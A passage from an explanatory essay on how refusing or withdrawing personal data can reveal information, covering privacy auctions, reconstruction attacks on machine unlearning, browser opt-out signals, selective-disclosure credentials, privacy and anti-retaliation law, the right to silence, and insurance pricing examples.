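A firm could also pay each person whatever they ask for their data, so that nobody has to refuse. A driver who turns down a $50 discount has shown that they want more than $50, so a refusal is in effect a very high asking price. If the people with the most to hide ask for the most, their asking prices would still reveal them.

Ghosh and Roth studied this problem in a model where a hospital holds one verified fact about each patient, such as whether they have an embarrassing condition. An analyst wants to know how many patients have it and pays them for the use of their data. The patients cannot lie about the condition, but they can lie about how much the loss of privacy would cost them. The analyst sees only a total published under differential privacy, never any individual's answer.

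Buying data from the cheapest sellers can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose 30 of 100 patients have a condition and want $50 each for their data, while the other 70 want $5. An analyst who buys from the 50 cheapest pays $250 and finds no cases. Ghosh and Roth note that most earlier work on differential privacy missed this source of error because it assumed a small reward would persuade everyone to take part.

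They design auctions that come close to the lowest possible cost for a given accuracy, as long as the analyst pays only for using the medical fact. But the asking price can reveal that fact. In their example, Alice visits an oncologist and then greatly raises her price for her medical data. Anyone who sees the change can guess her diagnosis, even if the analyst never buys her data.

Ghosh and Roth prove that, in general, no auction can compensate people for the privacy they lose through their asking prices and still produce a useful estimate. A person might value privacy at any amount, so even a faint hint in the asking price could require a payment larger than the analyst can afford. Some protection is possible if everyone's price is known to lie within a fixed range. *Approximately Optimal Auctions for Selling Privacy when Costs are Correlated with Data* (2012) studies the same problem.

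A flat offer that everyone accepts avoids the leak, because no one reveals anything by accepting. In the hospital example, the analyst would have to pay each of the 100 patients $50, for a total of $5,000, although 70 of them would have accepted $5.

### Taking data back

People can also refuse late, by sharing their data and later asking the firm to delete it. Others can then compare the firm's figures or models with and without that data.

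Updating an average after someone withdraws can reveal that person's data. In the first round of the driver example, 40 drivers had shared their records, and their average hard-braking count was 3. Suppose one of them withdraws and the insurer correctly recalculates the average for the remaining 39 as 2.974. Anyone who saw both averages can multiply each by its number of drivers and subtract to get the missing driver's count, 4.

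*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same subtraction works on prediction models. Linear regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of facts, and deleting one person's record shifts the weights in a way that depends directly on that record. Someone who has the weights from before and after the deletion, and some public data about similar people, can recover the record almost perfectly.

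The attack works even when deletion is thorough, since the researchers retrained their models from scratch without the deleted person's record. The models were also so simple that they had seemed safe. With access to only one model, the researchers could do little better than guess whether someone's record had been in its training data, so most of the risk came from the deletion request.

Retraining a large model is expensive, so firms may instead adjust the existing one until it behaves as if it had never been trained on the deleted data. This *approximate unlearning* can leave clearer traces than retraining does. *TRACE* (2026) tried to reconstruct deleted text by comparing language models before and after deletion. The score for exact reconstruction was 51 out of 100 with full access to both models and 27.5 with access only to their outputs. When the model was fully retrained instead,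 the score fell to 5. Retraining therefore looks much safer for language models than for linear regression, probably because retraining a large network changes its weights in many ways unrelated to the deleted text.

*Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that deleting one person's data from a model also made the people whose data remained easier to identify. An attack that compared the model before and after the deletion was up to 22.7 percent more accurate than the best attack on either version alone.

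Defenses have improved, but all have drawbacks. Maheri, Cadet and colleagues (2025) observe in *WARP* that approximate unlearning usually leaves the new model very close to the old one, so the small difference between them points to the deleted record. Because a neural network can make the same predictions with many different sets of weights, WARP disguises the change by moving the model to a more distant set. On image classifiers, this cut the attackers' advantage by up to 64 percent when they could see only outputs and by up to 92 percent when they had full access.

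Bertran and colleagues recommend differential privacy, which suits this problem because it limits how much any record could have changed the model. However, it can greatly reduce accuracy. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) found that differential privacy stopped the attack but could make the model unusable. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* compared three defenses and found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, balanced privacy and accuracy better than differential privacy did. For language models, *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing defenses had only limited effect.

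All these attacks need two versions of a model, which outsiders often cannot get. American car insurers publish their pricing rules, but thousands of customers join or leave between versions, so a single withdrawal would be hard to pick out. Employees and contractors who keep old copies pose a greater risk.

A more basic difficulty is that people may ask for deletion because of what a model does to them. Chourasia and Shah (2022), in *Forget Unlearning*, prove that even complete retraining then does not guarantee the deleted record's privacy, because the remaining records now depend on the deleted one. Suppose an insurer publishes its prices and the drivers who brake hardest respond by withdrawing their records. The gaps in the next file reveal that these drivers brake hard, just as an ordinary refusal does.

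Removals are easier to detect in a list of names than in a model. California's Delete Act lets residents ask hundreds of data brokers to erase their information with one request, and the brokers were due to start processing these requests by August 2026. A company that bought a broker's list the year before can compare it with the new one to see who is missing. Some of those people will have died or moved away, which makes it slightly harder to tell who asked to be deleted.

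### Opt-out signals in web browsers

A browser setting lets a person opt out at every website, but each website has to receive the refusal to obey it. The first widely used version, *Do Not Track*, was a signal that browsers sent when the user switched it on. No law required websites to obey it, and most did not.

The signal could even help websites follow the people who sent it. Trackers can recognize a browser by its *fingerprint*, a combination of details such as screen size and installed fonts. SC Media cites a survey in which 23.1 percent of respondents had deliberately turned on Do Not Track. If a tracker had narrowed a visitor down to 1,000 browsers and the signal was unrelated to the other details, it would cut the number to about 231. Apple removed the setting from Safari in 2019. WebKit's *Intelligent Tracking Prevention 2.1*, the announcement by Safari's developers, called it a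 "misleading and ineffective privacy control" that, if anything, made browsers easier to fingerprint.

The successor, *Global Privacy Control*, asks websites not to sell a person's data or share it with third parties, and some state laws back it. Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals*, report that California's rules require businesses to treat the signal as a valid opt-out. They list five California enforcement cases involving such signals, from the cosmetics retailer Sephora in 2022 to Disney and PlayOn Sports in 2026. Compliance is still poor in places. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining GPC*, reports a March 2026 audit of 7,634 sites in which Google ignored the signal 86 percent of the time.

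Global Privacy Control has a practical advantage over a choice made in a cookie banner. Christo Wilson, one of the speakers in the *Overview*, explained that a web page loads piece by piece and that the software recording the banner choice may load after the trackers have started. The signal arrives with the first request, so a site can keep the trackers from loading.

The Global Privacy Control signal marks people out just as Do Not Track did, though. W3C's draft standard, *Global Privacy Control (GPC)* (2025), acknowledges that the signal can divide users into two groups and so help with fingerprinting, unless it perfectly matches some other signal or the browser turns it on for everybody and lets nobody change it. A browser that also sent the signal for a random half of the users who hadn't asked for it would make it deniable, as deleted records do for drivers. But under the draft, browsers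 are expected to convey each user's preference as accurately as they can.

California's Opt Me Out Act will soon make the setting much more common. The law requires every browser on computers and phones to offer an opt-out signal by January 1, 2027, but does not require it to be on by default (Mahoney, 2026, *California's Opt Me Out Act*). The setting must be easy for "a reasonable person to locate and configure" (Orrick, 2025, *California enacts browser opt-out signal legislation*). In a test version of Safari, Heer found it as a vaguely labeled checkbox in the Advanced tab, away from the other privacy settings (2026, *Safari 27.3 Adds Support for Global Privacy Control*).

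On December 4, 2026, California's privacy regulator, CalPrivacy (2026), proposed rules that would name Global Privacy Control and require businesses to honor opt-out signals before loading tracking software that sells or shares personal data. The public can comment until January 20, 2027.

As more people turn on the browser opt-out signal, each will stand out less. There is little evidence that any firm treats the signal as a bad sign, and it reveals less about a person than refusing a car monitor does. An advertiser that loses track of someone's browsing also has less to gain from guessing why than an insurer setting a premium has from guessing why a driver refused a monitor.

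### Proving one fact at a time

A *selective-disclosure credential* is a digital record, signed by an issuer such as a government office or a bank, that lets a person prove one fact without revealing the rest of the record. Someone who keeps one on their phone can prove, for example, that they are over 18 without revealing their name or date of birth. The receiver checks the issuer's signature and learns nothing else.

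Instead of a log of every trip, a driver could give the insurer a certificate from an independent company that reads the monitor and certifies only that the driver's expected cost is $400 or less. If the insurer accepted no other certificate, the chain of disclosures would stop after one step. The $200 and $400 drivers would show the certificate and pay $300 each. The $600, $800 and $1,000 drivers could not get one, so all 60 of them would stay silent and pay $800 each.

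The insurer has a strong incentive to accept more certificates. If it also accepted ones for $200, $600 and $800, the chain would be complete and each group would pay exactly its own cost, without the insurer seeing a braking record.

Narrow proofs also make sharing less unpleasant. Earlier, when the monitor bothered every driver as much as a $150 charge would, the $800 drivers stayed silent and the silent price was $900. Suppose a certificate bothers drivers only as much as a $50 charge would. The $800 drivers now prefer to share, and the silent price rises to $1,000. The 60 safest drivers each gain $100 because sharing bothers them less, the $800 drivers each gain $50, and the 20 costliest drivers each lose $100. Four out of five drivers would be better off with the certificate than with the monitor, although the $600 drivers would still be $50 worse off than if the insurer had never asked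 for anything.

Selective credentials are the kind of easy verification that Peppet expected to speed up unraveling. They protect people's other secrets well, but they also take away the most respectable reason for refusing. A driver can explain declining a monitor that logs every trip by saying they don't want anyone to know where they go, but would find it much harder to explain declining to show a one-line certificate.

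With age checks, too, an anonymous credential would give adults less reason to refuse to prove their age, so a chatbot provider would have a stronger case for restricting everyone who still declined.

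## Laws that forbid asking, telling or using

Random blanking fails if safe drivers can send in their records another way, and an easy certificate makes people who won't show one look worse, so these technical measures need a law behind them. Peppet sorted the possible laws into three kinds: a "don't ask" rule bars the insurer from requesting the information, a "don't tell" rule bars the applicant from revealing it, and a "don't use" rule bars the insurer from acting on it.

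The table shows how each rule would affect the 100 drivers if sharing were free. A "don't use" rule can apply to the driving record, to the refusal or to both.

| Rule | The $200 drivers pay | The $1,000 drivers pay | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $200 | $1,000 | 80 drivers share |
| Don't ask | $200 | $1,000 | 80 drivers share unasked |
| Don't tell | $600 | $600 | nobody may share |
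| Don't use the record | $600 | $600 | everybody accepts a monitor |
| Don't use the refusal | $200 | $600 | the insurer loses $12,000 a year |
| Don't use either | $600 | $600 | nobody gains by sharing |

### Bans on asking

American employers may not ask job applicants whether they have a disability, and some states forbid questions about religion or politics. Like most salary-history bans, these rules leave applicants free to volunteer the answer. Peppet quotes the economist Robert Frank on laws against asking women about marriage and plans for children. A woman whose answer would please the employer has good reason to mention it anyway, so the employer can assume that women who say nothing would have given the least welcome answer.

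A ban on asking changes nothing for the 100 drivers, because the $200 group sends in its records unprompted and the rest of the chain follows. The ban is a weak form of no-collection, since the insurer cannot demand records but may accept them. It does not restrict inference or detriment.

Real applicants volunteer information less readily than Frank's argument implies. As with salaries, their silence is therefore only a weak sign of what they are withholding, so a ban on asking can protect them even though employers are still free to draw conclusions from silence.

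A ban may also make employers more interested in the missing fact. Liu (2024), in *From Information Restrictions to Employer Accountability*, gave people with hiring experience a budget to spend in a hiring simulation. They sought out candidates' age, race and gender and were willing to pay for this information because they believed it would help them find the most productive worker. In a second survey, participants could also buy information about candidates' performance, and they stopped looking for the demographic facts. Liu calls the evidence exploratory. If it holds up, employers need better information about candidates as well as a ban on asking.

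### Bans on telling

American law forbids banks to publish what government examiners conclude about them. Without this rule, a bank with a good report would publish it in a crisis, and customers would move their money there. Banks that kept quiet would then lose deposits they might have needed in order to recover. Because no bank may publish its examiners' conclusions, customers can't infer anything from a bank's silence. The rule meets all three standards for honoring an opt-out, though in an unusual sense, because banks have no disclosure to opt out of.

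A ban on disclosure hurts people with favorable information. A driver whose risk warrants a $200 premium would pay $600 and could not lawfully prove to the insurer that the price was too high. Peppet thought that forbidding people to describe themselves on a résumé would be bizarre, and also unconstitutional because the First Amendment protects their speech. A ban may be easier to justify for banks, because they are already closely regulated and bank runs do exceptional damage.

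People also find other ways to convey the forbidden fact. Some elite American colleges promise to ignore whether applicants need financial aid. Peppet cites research on early decision, under which applicants commit to one college and so cannot compare aid offers. Students who need aid tend to avoid it, so a college can get a richer class by filling more places with early applicants, without asking about money. Drivers could reveal their risk through their choice of *deductible*, the part of a claim that the customer pays. Those who expect few claims lose little by accepting a high one, so an insurer that never sees a braking record could still attract them with cheap high-deductible policies.

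Peppet also mentions a proposal to make telling impossible. Presidents would keep encrypted diaries that nobody, including the president, could open until the president had died. The public could then infer nothing from a president's failure to produce the diary during a scandal. Like the driver whose car is too old for a monitor, the president would be unable to share the information, but the president could prove it.

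### Bans on using

Peppet thought "don't use" rules were the most likely to work. His examples include a federal rule against denying credit because of a bankruptcy more than ten years old, state limits on what car-rental companies may do with tracking data, and the ban on health insurers' use of genetic tests. If a firm cannot act on good news, nobody gains by sharing it, so the chain of disclosures never starts.

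A ban on using information works only if it also covers the refusal to share it. Suppose a law forbade insurers from using braking records to set prices but let them charge more for declining a monitor. The readings could no longer raise anyone's price, so even the $1,000 drivers would accept the device to avoid the charge. Insurers would be collecting readings they could not use, and only drivers who objected to being watched would pay extra. A ban on using driving records would not have affected AnPac's discount either, since AnPac never received any.

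A rule that covers the refusal but not the record would in effect make PUC compulsory. Refusers would keep paying $600, the safest drivers would get their discounts, and someone would have to make up the $12,000 shortfall.

Peppet expected "don't use" rules to be hard to pass, because people with good records would side with the firms. The dispute would then divide consumers, who had been on the same side against companies in earlier privacy campaigns. Congress considered the ban on genetic discrimination for over a decade before passing it. But California, New York and Connecticut acted soon after the first complaints about trackers in rental cars, and several states forbade employers to require implanted identification chips before any employer had tried it.

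### Refusing without detriment in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains something close to the no-detriment standard. If a firm relies on consent to process personal data, people must have given that consent freely. Under the regulation's preamble, consent is not free if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment".

In its 2020 guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, gives the example of a bank that asks customers to let other firms use their payment details for marketing. If customers who refuse would lose their account or, in some cases, pay a higher fee, nobody's consent is valid. The board allows some rewards for agreeing, but the firm must be able to show that people were still free to refuse.

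This leaves the baseline uncertain. An insurer would have a good case if it kept refusers at $600 and gave sharers a discount, but a poor one if it let the price for refusers rise to $1,000. Either way, it would advertise a discount for sharing, so a regulator would need to know what refusers would have paid without the program.

The remedy is also indirect, because a penalty for refusing invalidates the consent of the people who agreed. An insurer that surcharges refusers could therefore lose the right to hold the sharers' records, and with it the whole program, which is a strong reason not to add the surcharge. But consent is only one of the regulation's legal grounds for processing data. An insurer that sells a policy priced by monitored driving can argue that it needs the readings to carry out the contract, in which case the consent rules do not apply.

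The GDPR has no rule about drawing conclusions from a refusal. But a record that someone refused is personal data, so an insurer needs a legal ground to use it. If the insurer made the record to respect the person's choice, it cannot freely reuse it for pricing. A regulator could probably use these provisions to establish a rule against drawing conclusions from refusals.

So far, cases about collection are easier to find. In October 2026 the French regulator fined the retailer Fnac €7 million because its app, which had 37,400 users a day, kept sending data after people had refused consent (Rijo, 2026, *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent*). Fnac had a month to comply or face a further €10,000 a day. An investigator can catch this kind of breach by watching what an app transmits, whereas a surcharge for refusing is set inside the firm.

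The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), platforms should present the options equally and, while a user has profiling switched off, should stop collecting and processing data to profile that user. Inferring something about users from their choice to switch profiling off would arguably be profiling too, so the guidance may also cover such inferences.

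### Paying to refuse

In November 2023 Meta gave EU users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between consenting to personalized ads and paying for an ad-free subscription. Four months earlier, the EU's highest court had held that users who refuse unnecessary data processing must be able to get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025), Meta reads the judgment as approving its model.

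The EDPB (2024) took a stricter view of large platforms. It advised them to consider also offering a free version with ads that use little or no personal data. The law firm Hunton quotes the opinion's conclusion that a "binary choice" between consenting and paying will not produce valid consent in most cases. Detriment can include being shut out of a service that plays a prominent role in people's lives, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin.

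The European Commission reached a similar result under the Digital Markets Act, which governs the largest platforms and forbids them to degrade the service for people who use the choices the Act gives them. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for not offering a version that relied on less personal data, according to Digital Policy Alert. The European Commission (2025) later announced that Meta had agreed to let users choose, from January 2026, between sharing all their data and sharing less for more limited personalization. Meta has challenged both the fine and the EDPB's opinion in court, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

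An alternative does little good if people overlook it. Meta had already added a less personalized option in November 2024, but it appeared late in the sequence of screens, and unclear wording made it seem that users could ignore the later ones, according to the consumer group BEUC (2026).

These disputes all concern the terms offered to people who refuse, and barely address what a platform may infer about them. The campaign group noyb claims that more than 99 percent of people consent when the alternative is to pay. If so, the few who pay reveal that they have money to spare and care about privacy, which might be useful to an advertiser.

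A pending case could weaken the idea that a fee for withholding data is a detriment. The case concerns Facebook's registration page, which stated in 2015 that the service "is and remains free". The Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026) reports that Advocate General Laila Medina advised the judges in November 2026 that handing over personal data for commercial use is a form of payment, so the service was not free. Medina was interpreting consumer law, and the aim was honest advertising. But if data are a payment, a person who withholds them has not paid, and charging that person money starts to look like an ordinary price.

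### Asking again

A firm can also keep asking people who refuse until they agree. In October 2026 the EU's member states agreed on a draft that would make websites wait four months before repeating a cookie request that someone has refused (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament had not yet taken a position. The Digital Markets Act already limits the largest platforms to one repeat request a year.

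These waiting periods also protect the people who go on refusing. Suppose again that half of all drivers refuse for reasons unrelated to their driving, which keeps the silent price at $686. If each new request persuaded a fifth of these drivers who were still refusing, seven requests would reduce them to about a tenth of all drivers, and the silent price would rise to about $850. An insurer that asked monthly would reach that price in seven months. A four-month wait between requests would extend this to more than two years, and a one-year wait would extend it to seven years.

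### California's ban on retaliation

The California Consumer Privacy Act lets residents see, correct and delete the data a firm holds about them, stop the firm from selling it, and limit the firm's use of sensitive data. The California Civil Code's *Consumers’ Right of No Retaliation* (2023) forbids a firm to deny service, charge a different price or lower quality because someone used these rights, or to suggest that it will.

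The same section, reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, makes a large exception. Firms may pay people for their data and charge different prices if the difference is reasonably related to the data's value to the firm. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) give the example of a grocery store that drops a customer from its loyalty program for opting out of data sales. The store has broken the law unless it can show that the program's discounts are reasonably related to the value of the customer's data to the store.

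Suppose a car-rental company charged the 100 drivers by their driving records, and a $200 driver had the record deleted, which raised the price to $600. Under the exception, the company can argue that the record was worth $400, because without it the company could not safely offer the lower price. But the regulations list several acceptable ways to value data, including the profit the firm makes from them. That profit is zero here, because the company charges only what it expects to pay out. The permitted difference could therefore be anything from nothing to $400.

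Now suppose the company notices that drivers who delete their records cost $800 on average, and it charges them $800. The additional $200 reflects what the company learned from the deletion request, not the value of the deleted record. On a natural reading, the exception does not cover the $200, so a firm may withdraw a discount but may not charge for the inference. For the rights that the act protects, this reading would have much the same effect as PUC. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on this.

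The act does not clearly protect people who decline to provide optional data, and it expressly allows firms to pay to collect it. A driver who turns down a monitor may therefore have less protection than one who accepts it and later deletes the record.

The act does not cover most of the information an insurer collects to sell or service a policy. A separate rule, the California Code of Regulations' *Nondiscrimination*, bars California insurers from unfairly discriminating against customers who opt out of having their information disclosed or who withhold authorization to disclose medical records. Refusing to sell such a customer a policy counts as unfair. The rule mainly protects people who stop an insurer from passing their information on, and does not mention customers who decline to give the insurer information.

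### Opting out of an automated decision

California's newest rules let people refuse in another way, by asking a firm not to let software make decisions about them. The rules cover decisions about loans, housing, education, jobs and health care, but not insurance. Firms must comply from January 1, 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

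The rules apply only when the software replaces human judgment, or nearly does. They do not cover a firm if a person who understands the output reviews it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A firm also does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer, or if it uses the software solely to assess job applicants' ability and the software works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Fewer people will therefore have a right to refuse than the many who will have a right to an explanation or an appeal.

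People who opt out must have another way to get a decision, and the firm must describe it in advance. The firm may not retaliate, and it must wait 12 months before asking them to reconsider. A lender who rejected someone for opting out would break these rules. A loan officer who merely thought less of the applicant would be much harder to catch, especially if human reviewers already rejected more people than the software did.

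The most direct rule against inference is in a section on record-keeping. Firms must keep records of people's requests under the act, including opt-outs, for at least 24 months, and may use them only to review and improve their own compliance. A firm that trained a pricing model on these records would break the rule even if nobody's price changed. The rule does not cover a question left blank on an application form, because a blank is not a request under the act.

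### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argued that European law protects the data people supply much better than the conclusions firms draw from them. They proposed regulating inferences that are invasive or damaging to a reputation, hard to verify, and important to a decision. Before drawing such an inference, a firm would have to explain why the data are an acceptable basis for it, why it is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. People could then challenge inferences they thought unreasonable.

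An insurer that draws inferences from refusals could often pass the reliability test by pointing to a gap in claims like the one Jin and Vasserman found. A firm relying on correlations as weak as those in Lin's survey would struggle. The insurer would find it harder to explain why a refusal is an acceptable basis for an inference when it told customers they were free to refuse. The proposal, if adopted, would make firms answer that question but would not settle it, and two regulators could reasonably disagree.

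### The right to silence

Criminal courts have dealt with informative refusals for much longer than privacy regulators have. At Griffin's murder trial, the prosecutor told the jury that Griffin must have known what happened to the victim but had not testified. In *Griffin v. California* (1965) the Supreme Court forbade such comments, calling them "a penalty imposed by courts for exercising a constitutional privilege". In *Carter v. Kentucky* (1981) it held that, at the defendant's request, a judge must instruct jurors to draw no conclusion from the defendant's silence. Peppet gives *Carter* as an example of a "don't use" rule.

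This is a true no-inference rule, and it shows how hard such rules are to enforce against people. The judges in *Griffin* accepted that jurors might still draw the conclusion on their own, and jurors seem to do so. Bellin's *The Silence Penalty* (2018) reviews earlier experiments, reports a new one with 400 mock jurors, and concludes that declining to testify hurts a defendant about as much as a revealed criminal record. A pricing model is easier to control, because an auditor can rerun it on the same application with and without the refusal.

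The protection also applies only in criminal trials. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Supreme Court accepted that a court in a civil case may hold a party's silence against them. The right to silence is therefore a weaker precedent for insurance or lending than it first appears.

Since the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a jury in England and Wales may draw "such inferences as appear proper" if a defendant declines to testify, or relies in court on a fact they did not mention to the police but reasonably could have. Police officers now warn suspects that keeping quiet may harm their defense, but a jury cannot convict on silence alone.

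American courts treat breath and blood tests for alcohol differently from testimony. In *South Dakota v. Neville* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to tell jurors that a driver had refused a blood test. The court reasoned that because the state could lawfully have compelled the test, it did not wrong the driver by allowing a refusal and attaching a consequence to it. In the terms used for insurance, the test was closer to required information than to optional data. An insurer could make a similar argument about any question it is entitled to make compulsory.

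### Whether protected silence helps the innocent

Seidmann and Stein (2000), in *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent*, argued that the right to silence benefits innocent suspects even though they don't use it. Suppose the police question 60 guilty and 40 innocent suspects. The innocent all tell the truth, and 30 of the guilty confess whatever the rule. If jurors can't treat silence as evidence of guilt, perhaps 20 of the other guilty suspects stay silent and 10 falsely claim innocence. Jurors then hear 50 claims of innocence, of which 80 percent are true. If silence counts as evidence of guilt, all 30 falsely claim innocence. Jurors then hear 70 claims, of which 57 percent are true, so they have reason to believe each innocent suspect less.

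The argument depends on suspects being able to lie. A driver cannot fake a monitor's readings, so protecting drivers who refuse one does not make the records of those who share their data more believable. The argument does apply to job application questions whose answers an employer cannot check. In John's experiment, most participants who played marijuana smokers declined to say whether they had used drugs. If an employer treated refusing to answer as a yes, some of these participants would presumably say no instead, which would make an honest no from anyone else less believable.

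The English change partly tests the prediction that guilty suspects who give up silence will lie. A Home Office study by Bucke, Street and Brown (2000) found that the proportion of suspects who refused to answer any police questions fell from 10 to 6 percent, while the proportion who refused some questions fell from 13 to 10 percent. Confessions stayed at about 55 percent even though more suspects talked, which fits the prediction. These figures cannot show whether innocent suspects fared worse, because nobody knows which suspects were innocent.

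Bibas (2003) replied in *The Right to Remain Silent Helps Only the Guilty* that real suspects seldom calculate this way. Leo (1996) had observed 182 American interrogations, live or on recordings, and found that 78 percent of suspects gave up their rights and talked, and that people with felony records were much more likely to keep quiet. If few guilty suspects use the right instead of lying, it does little to help the innocent.

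### Auditing for a refusal penalty

A ban on using refusals does little unless someone can detect violations. As described earlier, an auditor can compare the firm's scores for refusers with those of a model trained only on everyone's required information. For the 60 first-round refusers, the auditor's model gives $600. A firm that charges them $800 penalizes them $200 for refusing, while a firm that follows PUC imposes no penalty.

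Detecting a small penalty takes many records. If yearly claims have a standard deviation of $3,000, an estimate based on 10,000 drivers is typically off by $30, too much to detect the $20 surcharge in the earlier example where 85 of 100 applicants refused. With 90,000 drivers, the typical error falls to $10, and the surcharge would be barely detectable.

What an auditor can find depends on the access the firm gives.

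| Access | What the auditor can learn | What remains hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes for invented applicants | prices with and without sharing | the price if the firm ignored refusals |
| Running the firm's model on chosen inputs | how a blank changes the score | whether refusers as a group pay more than they should |
| Full records with outcomes | the average penalty | changes that staff make after the model has scored someone |
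| Final decisions and prices from before the program | penalties added by staff, and any detriment | little, if the records are complete |

Even with full records, the comparison can mislead if the insurer has added a compulsory question about smartphones whose answers happen to separate sharers from refusers. The auditor's model will then charge refusers more as well, and the penalty will look like zero. The auditor should train a second model that leaves out any questions added since the program began. A lender that rejects every refuser has no repayment records for them, so an auditor would have to ask it to approve a random few and wait to see whether they repay.

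California's privacy agency has most of the powers it would need. It can audit a firm with or without notice, and can issue a subpoena if the firm does not cooperate. Firms that use software for the covered decisions must write a risk assessment explaining the software's logic and assumptions, and give it to the agency within 30 days if asked. The regulations suggest harms for a firm to consider, including higher prices based on profiling and pressure to give up unnecessary data, but they do not name a penalty for refusing.

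Individuals can ask how the software reached a decision about them, though firms may leave out trade secrets. One applicant's explanation might reveal that a blank lowered the score, but an auditor would need everyone's records to find out whether people who refuse get worse results on average. The auditor would also have to know who refused. California's log of requests would identify the people who formally opted out, but the auditor could identify those who left a field empty only if the firm recorded that it asked.

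## Who pays when refusing costs nothing

A law that stopped insurers from charging more for a refusal would leave the insurer of the 100 drivers $12,000 short. The $200 and $400 groups would share their data and pay $12,000 in total, which is what they cost. The other 60 drivers would refuse and pay $600 each, or $36,000 in total, but they cost $48,000.

The size of the gap depends on the numbers chosen, but some gap is unavoidable if four conditions hold. First, refusers pay the average cost of everyone with the same required information, which is also what PUC would charge them. Second, people share only to pay less. Third, sharing doesn't change what anyone costs to insure. Fourth, the insurer has to cover these customers' claims from their premiums alone.

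Refusers pay the average cost, and sharers pay that much or less, because nobody would share in order to pay more. If even one customer pays less, the average premium falls below the average cost and the insurer loses money. The insurer therefore breaks even only when every customer pays exactly the average cost, which leaves no reward for sharing.

Leemann and colleagues suggest that software could leave out the optional fact on a customer's behalf whenever it would raise their price. With these drivers, that arrangement would lose the same $12,000.

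An insurer that has to break even can give sharers a discount only by charging refusers more. Suppose it charges refusers a silent price and gives each sharer a discount equal to a fixed fraction of the difference between that price and their own cost. The insurer collects $60,000 in every row of this table.

| Silent price | Fraction given to sharers | $200 driver pays | $600 driver pays | $1,000 driver pays |
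|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600 | none | $600 | $600 | $600 |
| $650 | 33% | $500 | $633 | $650 |
| $700 | 56% | $422 | $644 | $700 |
| $800 | 83% | $300 | $633 | $800 |
| $1,000 | 100% | $200 | $600 | $1,000 |

Competition makes the seemingly sensible compromises in the middle rows hard to keep. In the $650 row, a rival could offer the $200 drivers a price of $400, and the insurer would lose the customers whose premiums kept the silent price down.

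### Discounts and surcharges

In the earlier case, 15 of the 100 applicants share and cost $484 each, while the 85 refusers cost $620 each. An insurer charging those prices could file $620 as its standard rate and advertise $136 off for sharing. It could equally file $484 and add $136 for refusing, and everyone's bill would be the same.

The two descriptions can be told apart only by comparison with the $600 that everybody paid before. Compared with that price, sharers save $116 and refusers pay about $20 more. Breaking even requires the 85 refusers to cover the 15 sharers' total savings of about $1,740. When few people share, each refuser's part is small enough to be mistaken for an ordinary price rise.

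According to Leemann and colleagues, many countries forbid insurers to raise the base premium for people who don't share their data, but allow bonuses for those who join a program. They cite American health insurance, where only location, age, tobacco use, type of plan and cover for dependents may affect the premium. A ban on surcharges protects people who refuse only if something else holds the base premium down. An insurer could raise its general rate from $600 to $620 in the year it launched the program, then offer participants $136 off, without formally surcharging anyone.

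### Where the money could come from

An insurer that keeps refusers at $600 can reward sharers only if one of the other three conditions fails.

The money could come from outside the group, such as from the insurer's shareholders, its other customers or taxpayers. It can't come from the same 100 drivers, because raising everyone's price by $120 would leave refusers paying $720. Shareholders may accept a loss for a while if the company can earn some of the money back when customers renew, as the company Jin and Vasserman studied did.

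A rule binding every insurer could keep safe drivers from taking their premiums elsewhere, though it would not supply the $12,000. If all insurers had to use the $650 row and every driver had to buy insurance, the $200 drivers would keep paying $500. Insurers would then compete to avoid refusers, because refusers cost more than $650 on average. A regulator would probably have to move money from insurers with many sharers to those with many refusers.

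Some people might share for reasons other than price, such as a liking for gadgets or because the device calls an ambulance after a crash. If half of each group shared, the 50 refusers would cost $600 on average and the insurer would break even. But 20 of the sharers would come from the two costliest groups and pay $200 or $400 more than if they had refused. Some of Jin and Vasserman's drivers did something like this because they signed up before they knew their readings. Relying on such sharers to keep a promise to refusers is uncomfortable, since it works best when bad drivers misjudge themselves.

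In the best case, sharing lowers costs. Suppose the three cheapest groups share and, like Jin and Vasserman's drivers, make 30 percent fewer claims while monitored. Their cost falls from $24,000 to $16,800. The $7,200 saved pays for an average discount of $120 for the 60 sharers, while the 40 refusers still pay $600 each. The insurer breaks even, and nobody pays more than before the program.

The 60 sharers still subsidize the refusers. They now cost an average of $280 each and pay $480, so together they pay $12,000 more than they cost, which covers the refusers' costs beyond their premiums. They paid the same subsidy before the program, when they cost $400 each and paid $600. The savings have lowered their premiums without reducing the subsidy.

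The same rival could undercut this arrangement. With monitoring, a $200 driver costs $140, and an insurer with no refusers to support could charge that. The discount also has to depend on the readings, or drivers would have no reason to brake gently, and it lasts only as long as the device stays in the car. And $120 is not much when the average driver needs about $93 to accept a monitor. Jin and Vasserman estimate that their company's program produced a combined annual gain for drivers and the company of $13.30 per driver, or 1.7 percent of the premium. Few drivers took part, so a program with more participants could produce a larger gain.

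### What insurers may ask about genes

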